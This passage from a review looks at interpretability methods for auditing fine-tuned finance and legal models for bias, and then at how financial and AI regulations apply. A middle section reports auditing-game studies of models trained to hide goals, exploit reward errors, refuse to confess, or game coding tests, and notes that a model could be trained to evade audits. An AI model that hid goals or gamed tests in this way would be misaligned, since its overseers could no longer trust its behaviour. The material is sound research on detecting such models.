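The last column gives slopes, which measure the change from neutral to one end of the scale, so its numbers are not directly comparable with gaps between two groups. But for Llama 3.1 and the finance model Fin-Llama3, steering revealed a dependence on gender that changing the stated gender either missed or showed in the wrong direction, and the results with names confirmed it. This is good evidence that steering detected a real bias. The results with names also mean that a better choice of prompts could have found the bias without access to the model's activations.

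The court task is harder to interpret. The only evidence in each case was a sentence spoken by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream English. For the legal model Saul-7B, using African American English raised convictions by 2.9 points, while steering towards the Black end of the race direction gave a slope of 19.7. But a race direction made from different texts gave a slope of only 4.6, and stating that the speaker was Black instead of white lowered convictions by 14.7 points. The researchers suggest that the two directions differ partly because they come from different layers. An auditor could report that Saul's verdicts depended on race-related information, but the size and even the sign of the bias varied with how the test presented race.

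Steering can also disturb other information relevant to a decision. In the credit task, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings came from factors such as credit history and employment. Steering on gender changed the shares for the leading factors by at most one percentage point.

### Removing race and gender directions

Instead of varying a direction, an auditor can set it to the same value for everyone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for hiring decisions. For a direction u of length 1, their edit is

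$$x' = x - (u \cdot x - b)\,u$$

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. Every candidate then has the same position on the race or gender direction.

The models seemed fair on short, simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's culture statement or a rule to accept only the top 10%, the models consistently favored Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues found the opposite racial gap in lending. A lender should therefore test with its real instructions and look for bias in both directions.

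The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models tested. It also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race, even though the researchers built the race direction from separate, artificial examples. General knowledge scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even when these influenced the decision.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) found a smaller benefit from a similar method in lending. Steering with dense directions reduced racial disparities by 33% on average and by up to 70%. The paper's simplest test also shows that which group a model favors can depend on the question. At low credit scores, Mistral 7B generally offered Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants, but was more confident about approving Black applicants' loans.

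### Race latents in clinical models

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge notes through two Gemma 2 chat models and looked for the sparse latents that best predicted a patient's race. In both models, the best one responded to mentions of African American identity and also to cocaine use. In the smaller model, it also responded to incarceration and gunshot wounds.

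Steering with this latent raised the share of patients the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The latent therefore revealed a harmful association that did not appear in the models' written explanations.

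Ablating the latent reduced bias in a simple task. When asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the smaller model made 88% of them Black. Ablation lowered this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. But in five tests of more realistic decisions, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, ablating seven to nine race latents had no effect in three and a slight effect in two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

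Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, the models spread information about race over more latents and mix it with medical concepts. Removing all of these latents could then damage the models' medical judgment. A lender could face the same problem if latents for rented housing or irregular income carry both information about race and legitimate information about risk.

### Why a clean list of latents does not prove fairness

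Tripathy and Buckmann searched for race latents in Gemma-3 using public dictionaries with about 16,000 entries. None of the latents that differed most between Black and white names had a racial meaning, even though steering had shown that the activations contained race information. The dictionaries may have been too small, or the information may have been spread over many latents.

A simplified calculation shows how many weak latents can reveal a trait together. Suppose each of n latents has a slightly higher average value for one group, by δ standard deviations, and the latents vary independently. Adding their values together gives a difference of

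$$\delta_{\text{total}} = \frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n}} = \delta\sqrt{n}$$

If δ is 0.1, a single latent has an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. But 400 independent latents like this have a combined difference of 2 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.92. In a loan model, these latents might respond to local employers, bus routes, types of housing and surnames. An auditor reading their labels one by one might find nothing about race. Real latents overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy.

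To check for such a combination, the auditor can train one classifier to predict race from all the latents together, and another to predict it from the original activations in case the dictionary missed something. If either classifier succeeds, the model represents race, but the loan decision may not depend on the same combination.

Internal edits can test whether a decision depends on race without a complete list of proxies. The auditor moves the activations along a race direction and checks whether the decision changes, which doesn't require knowing which latents contribute. Karvonen and Marks's result with colleges supports this approach, since a direction learned without colleges still removed the bias that colleges caused. Finding no effect is less conclusive, because a direction built from names may not capture what the model infers from postcodes. To check, the auditor can hold the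 activations constant along the race direction and swap comparable postcodes. If decisions still change, the model is using the neighbourhood in a way that the direction doesn't capture.

### Comparing bias before and after fine-tuning

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measured changes in bias without sparse latents. Because fine-tuning can move all the activations, they described each sentence by its similarity to the same 1,000 reference sentences in each model. They then calculated, for each social group,

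$$B = \bar D_{\text{negative}} - \bar D_{\text{positive}}$$

where the two terms are the average distances from sentences about the group to unfavorable and favorable statements. If B falls after fine-tuning, the group has moved closer to the unfavorable statements.

Across three model families, this change correlated with changes in biased answers in 15 of 18 settings, though the link was weak for Gemma, the smallest model. The test takes about three minutes per model. The researchers trained the models on mixtures of harmful and harmless data, so the results may not apply to ordinary financial training. Part of the change could also reflect the models refusing less often rather than becoming more biased. The researchers recommend using the measure to detect that a model has become more biased, not to identify the groups affected.

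An auditor who sees a race latent weaken after fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that the model has become fairer. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compares a model before and after alignment training, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harm. The training made the model reject openly racist statements more often. But on an association test where an unbiased model would score 50%, the rate at which it linked "black" with negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The paper attributes this to the aligned model treating "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When the prompts included names that suggested race, the rate was 38.5%.

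The choice of base model for comparison also matters. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), a study of hiring models, found no significant change in bias between one fine-tuned model and its own base. It compared two larger tuned models with that same smaller base, so for those two it couldn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and size. The choice of reference similarly limits what we can conclude about bias from the political latents found in Qwen.

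No study has yet applied this test to sparse methods. *Delta-Crosscoder* could compare race-related latents in a lending model and its base, but none of its ten test models had a planted demographic bias. Cyberey and colleagues audited Fin-Llama3 and Saul-7B but not the models these were built from, so their results can't show whether financial or legal training increased the bias.

A practical next step would be to run the audit on each pair of base and fine-tuned models. The auditor would need to build a race or gender direction separately for each model, in case fine-tuning had rotated it, and then repeat the test using the base model's direction in both. If the tuned model was more sensitive than the base model in both versions of the test, and also showed a larger gap when names were swapped, the auditor would have good evidence that fine-tuning had increased the bias.

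## Whether feature methods find more than simpler audits

An auditor can swap the names on a loan application without seeing any of the model's activations. Feature methods need that access, and often millions of tokens to train a dictionary, so they are worth the cost only if they find problems that simpler audits miss. The simpler audits include questioning the model, reading its training data and averaging the difference between two models' activations. Another is a linear probe, a classifier that the auditor trains on labeled examples to detect one chosen thing, such as a request for help with fraud:

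$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here x is the activation, training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability.

### Games with a hidden goal

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a known flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewarded its answers, and to keep this goal secret. Three of the four teams found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not. Unlike the others, it had access to neither the model's activations nor its training data, so its failure doesn't show how much access to the activations mattered.

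In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI agent played the same game and could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, internal evidence suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model. These success rates may be too favourable because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent. The game is still good evidence for combining internal evidence with training data when an auditor has both.

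### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

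With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also worked only with text. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target continues plain text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |

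SAEs helped little on any type of model. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, adding an internal tool lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points on average.

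SAEs helped in some cases. One model opposed AI regulation, and the agent discovered this through ordinary conversation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in 8 runs. With each of two of the text tools, it succeeded in 15.

In other cases, the agent had useful evidence and didn't follow it up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They also found it with text tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts for plain-text continuation, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. A stronger agent, or a human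 validator who knows lending, might make better use of the same evidence.

AuditBench is weaker evidence against crosscoders than against SAEs. Its SAE tool listed the most active latents on 50 general prompts without comparing them with the original Llama's, so most of what the agent read was ordinary language processing. A comparison with the original Llama would have removed it.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for comparing models. An improved baseline, in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs, performed about as well as an SAE-based method and tended to describe the differences more abstractly. For a bank, "plays down risk" may be a more useful finding than a latent for one particular phrase, although an auditor can steer or ablate the latent.

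### The case against sparse autoencoders

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies up to October in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the auditor already knows what to detect. Some earlier studies found that classifiers using SAE latents beat those using ordinary activations, but part of this advantage came from comparison with weak baselines. The gap shrank when researchers let the ordinary classifier use every token, as the SAE classifier did, instead of only the last one.

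The survey also recommends trying dense directions before SAEs for steering. In a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, directions taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, while those built from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

Another criticism is that the latents depend on how the dictionary was trained. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Chance also affects which latents appear. In the comparison of Llama with Qwen, several appeared in only some of the training runs.

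Good interpretability scores can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised language models scored about as well as SAEs trained on real ones in several settings. Even a random model gives the word "mortgage" its own activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word, and a language model can label it correctly, although the random model has learned nothing. An auditor should therefore run the same analysis on a random model, as the study of market data did, before treating a readable latent as evidence of learning.

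Reconstruction error can distort causal tests as well. Suppose an auditor replaces the activation x with its SAE reconstruction x′ minus a refusal latent's contribution, and refusals fall from 95% to 60%. If replacing x with the full x′ already lowers refusals to 65%, removing the latent accounts for only 5 of the 35 points. The auditor can avoid this by subtracting the latent's contribution from x itself, which keeps the information the SAE failed to reconstruct.

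### Better reconstruction, worse detection

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the latents are useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-written documents from human ones. They trained simple classifiers on SAE latents from the base model and from the tuned model. As of October 2026, this was a rare direct comparison of dictionaries from before and after fine-tuning.

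The tuned model's SAE reconstructed activations much better than an SAE adapted to the same texts on the base model. At layer 13, it left 3.4% of the variance unexplained and used about 24 latents per token, compared with 15.5% and about 68 for the base model's SAE. The table shows how well each classifier detected AI-written text. The familiar-text column uses text from the same collection as the training data, and the other two use text from elsewhere.

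| Classifier | Familiar text (AUC) | COLING test set (AUC) | RAID test set (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, without an SAE | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Base model, public SAE | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Base model, adapted SAE | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Tuned model, adapted SAE | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |

The tuned model's latents worked best of the three sets on familiar text and worst on unfamiliar text, where the tuned model also did badly without an SAE. The SAE therefore seems to have reproduced the model's own weakness, which is what an auditor of that model would want. The SAE's low error probably reflects simpler activations, since a model trained only to choose between "human" and "AI" can discard much of its information about language. A finance chatbot still has to generate text, so its activations may not simplify as much.

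Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the latents' descriptions were informative. They asked a Gemini model to rewrite AI-written documents so that the classifiers would judge them human. A plain request changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts. When Gemini received descriptions of the active latents and could revise its text three times, it changed between 60% and 100% of them. The descriptions captured what these classifiers used. But the classifiers took the latents as inputs, so the test doesn't show that the original detector relied on the same things.

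### Probes that ignore the rule

Probes are also limited, because a high score doesn't show what a probe responds to. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines probes and guard models, which are separate models that screen text for violations. A bank might use either to check whether its assistant follows a rule.

Each of their cases pairs a written rule with a description of what someone did, and the cases cover 20 fields, including data protection and finance. Their main probe is a direction from the average activation on violating cases to the average on compliant ones. It scores a new case by how far its activation lies along that direction. The researchers removed parts of the text and retrained both the probe and a classifier that only counts words.

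| Text provided | Probe (AUC) | Word counts (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and description | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Description only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Removing the rule or replacing it with one from another field did not change the probe's results. The probe had learned how violations are usually worded. Word counts did nearly as well, both here and on the passages about trade-secret law.

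To separate the rule from the description, the researchers built 200 sets, each with two rules and two descriptions. For example, one rule might require firms to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require firms to keep them for at least 90 days. A firm that keeps records for 400 days would break only the first rule, and a firm that deletes them after 30 days would break only the second. The answer therefore depends on both the rule and the description. On these cases, the original probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. The best probe retrained on such cases reached only 0.67. A language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately, and 0.849 on a smaller sample when it could reason step by step.

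One guard model, built to apply whatever policy the user supplies, correctly identified which clause applied more than 90% of the time. But when researchers replaced the violated clause with one that permitted the conduct, the model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that a detector applied the clause it cites.

After calibration on other collections, the probe scored 0.737 on TRIDENT's professional finance requests and 0.549 on its law requests, while word counts scored 0.836 and 0.865. A bank should run a word-count classifier alongside any probe or SAE classifier, since counting words takes almost no compute and may do better.

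The same group tested language models' own verdicts in *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). Four general models judged cases from the same 20 fields with 90% to 92% accuracy, but a guard model adapted to the task did little better than chance. Across all five models, deleting the rule changed 5.3% of verdicts, reversing its obligations changed 7.0%, and replacing it with another field's rule changed 8.2%.

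A verdict that stays the same may still be correct. The model may know the law from its training, or the description may make the violation obvious. The standard prompt also cut rules off after 300 characters, which could have removed the decisive clause. Among cases where deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of verdicts. This shows that the models can use a rule, although a high rate was likely because the rule already mattered in these cases.

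The text-only test was enough to reveal the problem. The researchers also measured how far each change to the rule moved the activations along the compliance direction. The movement was 13% to 23% of the usual score, but verdicts did not reliably change most in the fields where it was largest. An auditor of a compliance assistant should start by changing the rule and reading the verdicts, then use internal evidence to investigate why verdicts stay the same.

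### Can a dictionary find the unexpected?

The usual defence of SAEs is that a probe only detects what the auditor trained it to detect, while an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to check. Lamsiyah and colleagues partly agree, and consider SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of detailed features helps with discovery or with many different questions.

Some of the evidence supports this defence. The latent for copyright refusals in OpenAI's open model was a surprise, and a probe for violence or fraud would not have found it. In the text-detector study, the detectors were nearly perfect at identifying AI-written peer reviews, which made Dugan and colleagues suspect a shortcut. One of the most influential latents was active on double colons after bold headings. It appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. This could not be seen from the accuracy score, and a detector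 that depends on such formatting could fail when the format changes.

However, this defence is stronger against probes than against other simple audits. AuditBench's text tools also needed no prior knowledge of the hidden behaviour, and they found it more often than SAEs did. The activation difference lens needs no list of suspected flaws either, and it has matched Delta-Crosscoder on most of the known flaws tested so far. In the peer-review example, counting punctuation marks might also have exposed the double colons.

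The early warning from OpenAI's toxic persona latent is also less impressive as a discovery, because the researchers already knew which latent to watch. A probe for the same behaviour might have given the same warning. Crosscoders can misclassify old concepts as new, so an auditor who uses them also has to check for these errors.

A developer could also train a model to look clean under any of these methods, so a clean result is weaker evidence when the developer knows in advance how the auditor will test the model.

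It makes sense for a lender with a limited budget to start with varied prompts, a search of the fine-tuning data and the activation difference lens. A dictionary is most useful after that, when these checks give conflicting results or the lender wants to look for changes they would all miss. If a latent suggests a problem, such as advice that plays down risk, the lender can collect examples and train a probe to detect it. The probe will take less compute to run on every answer than the dictionary, but the lender should test it on cases where wording and meaning conflict.

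Measuring what the dictionary adds would take a different kind of game. AuditBench includes no harmless models and allows ten guesses, so it doesn't penalise false alarms. Anthropic has designed a blind game that does test for false alarms, with three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. A version for lending could include ordinary fine-tuned credit models alongside models with planted flaws. One team would use SAEs and crosscoders, and another would spend the same time and money on prompts, training data and probes. The organisers would count the flaws each team found and the harmless models it wrongly flagged.

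## What financial and legal regulators ask for

The main rules on AI in finance and law do not require evidence from a model's activations, so a lender would not have to use crosscoders even if they found flaws that cheaper audits missed. In most cases, banks approve their own models and lawyers choose their own tools, without a regulator's approval. Regulators can question those decisions later, so a bank or law firm has reason to keep good evidence about how a fine-tuned model behaves.

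### US banks approve their own models

From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on checking bank models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

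Under SR 26-2, each bank decides how closely to examine a model based on the model's exposure, purpose and inherent risk. Exposure means how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. A model that helps approve mortgages across a large portfolio would need rigorous checks. If a model matters little to the bank, it may be enough to list it and watch for changes in its use.

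Validation normally comes before a model's first use. An urgent business need can justify using the model before it is validated, with limits on the model or closer monitoring. Reviewers need to provide what regulators call "effective challenge", which requires enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

Validation has three parts. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. The review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions, data and testing during development.

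Feature evidence would fit best under conceptual soundness. According to the guidance, a bank can't always evaluate a model's theoretical construction, and "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical. The guidance doesn't specify a method or a passing threshold. A crosscoder report could count as an interpretability measure, but so could a simple ranking of the inputs that most affect a credit score.

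### The gap for generative AI

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that a bank has fine-tuned to answer questions about loans, but the bank should still use its own risk management practices to choose suitable controls.

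It is less clear whether SR 26-2 covers a language model that a bank has adapted to output only a probability of default. The guidance covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. The adapted model started as a text generator but now produces such an estimate, so a cautious bank would treat it as covered.

SR 26-2 also sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Some summaries overstate its force. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* describes validation of suppliers' models as required, but the guidance presents it as sound practice. According to the same summary, the OCC rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

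Regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, a power the law firm Davis Polk describes as a backstop. But Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that the OCC and FDIC have since narrowed their supervisory standards through a new rule on unsafe or unsound practices, so regulators may now be able to act on fewer problems.

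An opinion article in American Banker argues that removing the old framework for generative AI was right, but that replacing it with nothing creates risk. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors these models and who challenges its conclusions. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. A bank would therefore be unwise to take the exclusion as permission to skip validation.

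In May, the consultancy Protiviti (2026) noted that the regulators had committed to a request for information on AI models, and Davis Polk expects future guidance to include AI principles. A request for information only collects comments, so it would not itself create new standards. By June, regulators had signaled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026).

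### When a supplier did the fine-tuning

Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model is still responsible for validating it, though an outside party can do the work. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies recognise that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but they consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking that the model suits its purpose.

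The guidance is addressed to banks and does not oblige suppliers to hand over model weights or activations. A bank that wants to compare a supplier's fine-tuned model with its base model would have to negotiate access in the contract or ask the supplier to run the comparison. For generative models, the bank would base its request on its own policy, since SR 26-2 does not cover them.

### What OCC examiners may look for

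The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general, adopted after an executive order, and does not mean the systems are smarter than people. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 leaves them out.

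The framework does not set expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may still influence banks, since knowing what examiners may ask gives them an obvious reason to prepare answers. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically follow such documents closely even when they are not binding.

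The OCC suggests basing scrutiny on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the system is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how much the system does without a person, and how easily the bank can explain its output, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

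The framework treats some established model risk principles as useful for generative AI but lets banks adapt them. A bank might change how often it validates a model, or how independent the reviewers are, depending on the consequences of failure and how quickly the model changes. It can also take into account that the same prompt may produce different answers, and that a supplier may update the model after the bank has approved it. An approval based on one version's latents would be out of date after such an update.

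The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing depend on how important the model's use is. Examiners may look at whether monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, such as a failure resulting from a lost safeguard.

Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, what it is not for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work. Morrison Foerster also lists an inventory that records each system's owner and where the system came from. The OCC does not require it, but a useful entry for a fine-tuned model would identify the exact base model and the version of the fine-tuning data, because an auditor needs both to repeat a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning.

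### State examiners and the Treasury

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents these agencies, published its own AI framework, with questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risks. The release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource for examining state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies.

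The state framework covers generative AI, unlike SR 26-2 (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November, states were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about documentation, risk management and consumer protection. Examiners could therefore ask a small state bank more specific questions about a fine-tuned chatbot than they would under the federal model guidance.

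The US Treasury has also begun to publish voluntary resources. In February 2026 it released a glossary of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned documents (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). A shared vocabulary could help with feature evidence, because even researchers use words such as "feature" and "interpretability" in several ways.

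### Reasons for refusing credit

Lending law is stricter than the guidance on models because it gives applicants enforceable rights. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Citing a low score or a failure to meet internal standards is not specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

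This duty applies whatever technology the lender uses to make the decision. If a language model rejects an application because of high debt and then writes "insufficient credit history", the lender has given a false reason. The finance model that Agarwal and colleagues tested gave unfounded reasons like this.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on lenders' use of AI. In the first, from 2022, it said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons for denying credit. It also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if that is not the real one. The circulars interpret an existing duty, so lenders would have to give accurate reasons even without them.

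Neither the act nor Regulation B specifies how a lender must identify the reasons. A lender could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes, or measure which latents contributed to the decision. If it used latents, it would still have to translate them into facts about the applicant, because "Latent 471 was active" would not tell applicants why they were refused a loan.

### The retreat from disparate impact

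US lending law prohibits treating applicants worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Regulators have also enforced a theory called disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender lacks a sufficient justification. A model that rejected applicants from certain ZIP codes might violate this standard even if nobody intended to discriminate.

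In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. Ncontracts reports that the CFPB, the housing department and the Federal Trade Commission are all retreating from the theory, while Illinois wrote it into state law in August 2026. A national lender may therefore have to justify a disparity in Illinois that federal agencies would no longer pursue.

The change makes the type of evidence more important. A difference in approval rates between two groups mainly supports a claim of disparate impact. Different decisions on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name are closer to unequal treatment, which remains illegal. Courts can also hold lenders to earlier commitments. A federal judge in New Jersey blocked a bank's attempt to end a consent order early. The order concerned redlining, the practice of avoiding lending in minority neighbourhoods.

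### Credit scoring and courts under the EU AI Act

The uses of AI that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and helping courts to research or interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The court category covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf. It normally excludes a law firm's contract-review assistant and software that only handles a court's administrative work.

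The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. For these two uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and no regulator or outside assessor has to approve the system before it goes on the market.

The required documentation describes the system's general logic, main design choices and training data. It also covers how the provider used or modified other companies' pretrained models, and what its tests showed about accuracy and possible discrimination. A comparison of latents could support this documentation, but the act doesn't require one. Public bodies such as courts, and lenders that score individuals, must also assess the system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first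 using it.

National authorities can examine the documentation and the training and test data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and their other checks have proved insufficient. For banks, the authority is usually the existing financial supervisor. The European Commission can separately evaluate general-purpose models and request technical access to do so, which is closer to the access a feature audit needs.

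Under the act's original text, the high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether a lender must already comply depends on the outcome of that proposal.

European applicants also have rights to an explanation. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit assessment that providing a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation under data protection law. The court suggested that a company could explain how a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. A lender could do this by changing the application and rerunning the model, without examining its activations.

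### When fine-tuning makes a firm a provider

A bank that adapts someone else's model can take over the original developer's role as provider in two ways. The first is by changing what the model is used for. A bank that turns a general chat model into a system for scoring loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system regardless of how much it fine-tunes the model, and changing only the model's instructions could be enough. The second is by substantially modifying an existing high-risk system that stays high-risk.

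The other way concerns general-purpose models, whose developers have separate duties under the act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm counts as the provider of a modified model if its additional training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²².

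Thomson-1.0-Small gives a sense of scale. Its base model uses about 3 billion weights for each token, and the continued pretraining covered 200 billion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per active weight per token, which gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{11}) = 3.6 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. This is about a ninth of the fallback threshold, although it leaves out the value training and reinforcement learning. Most banks fine-tune on far less text, so they are unlikely to become providers of a general-purpose model in this way. But the threshold measures computing effort and not changes in behaviour. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples, which would use a negligible fraction of it.

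### The UK, Singapore and the search for a common approach

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The regulator approves those capital models, while the bank approves its other models after independent validation. SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than SR 26-2 does. It includes models with qualitative outputs and does not exclude generative AI, so it can cover a fine-tuned chatbot. When a bank ranks its models by complexity, it may consider how interpretable and explainable they are, and, as in the US, it chooses the method.

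The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then apply suitable controls for fairness, explainability, testing and monitoring. They would not need the regulator's approval for each model. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final.

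The Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors from within the Bank for International Settlements, published a paper on explainability in September 2025. The paper notes that explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable, giving quite different explanations for similar cases. It suggests that supervisors could accept some models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For capital calculations, it suggests tighter limits, such as restricting complex models to certain types of exposure. Explanation would then be one safeguard among several, and a bank could partly compensate for a weak explanation with human review or restrictions on use.

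### Lawyers answer for their tools

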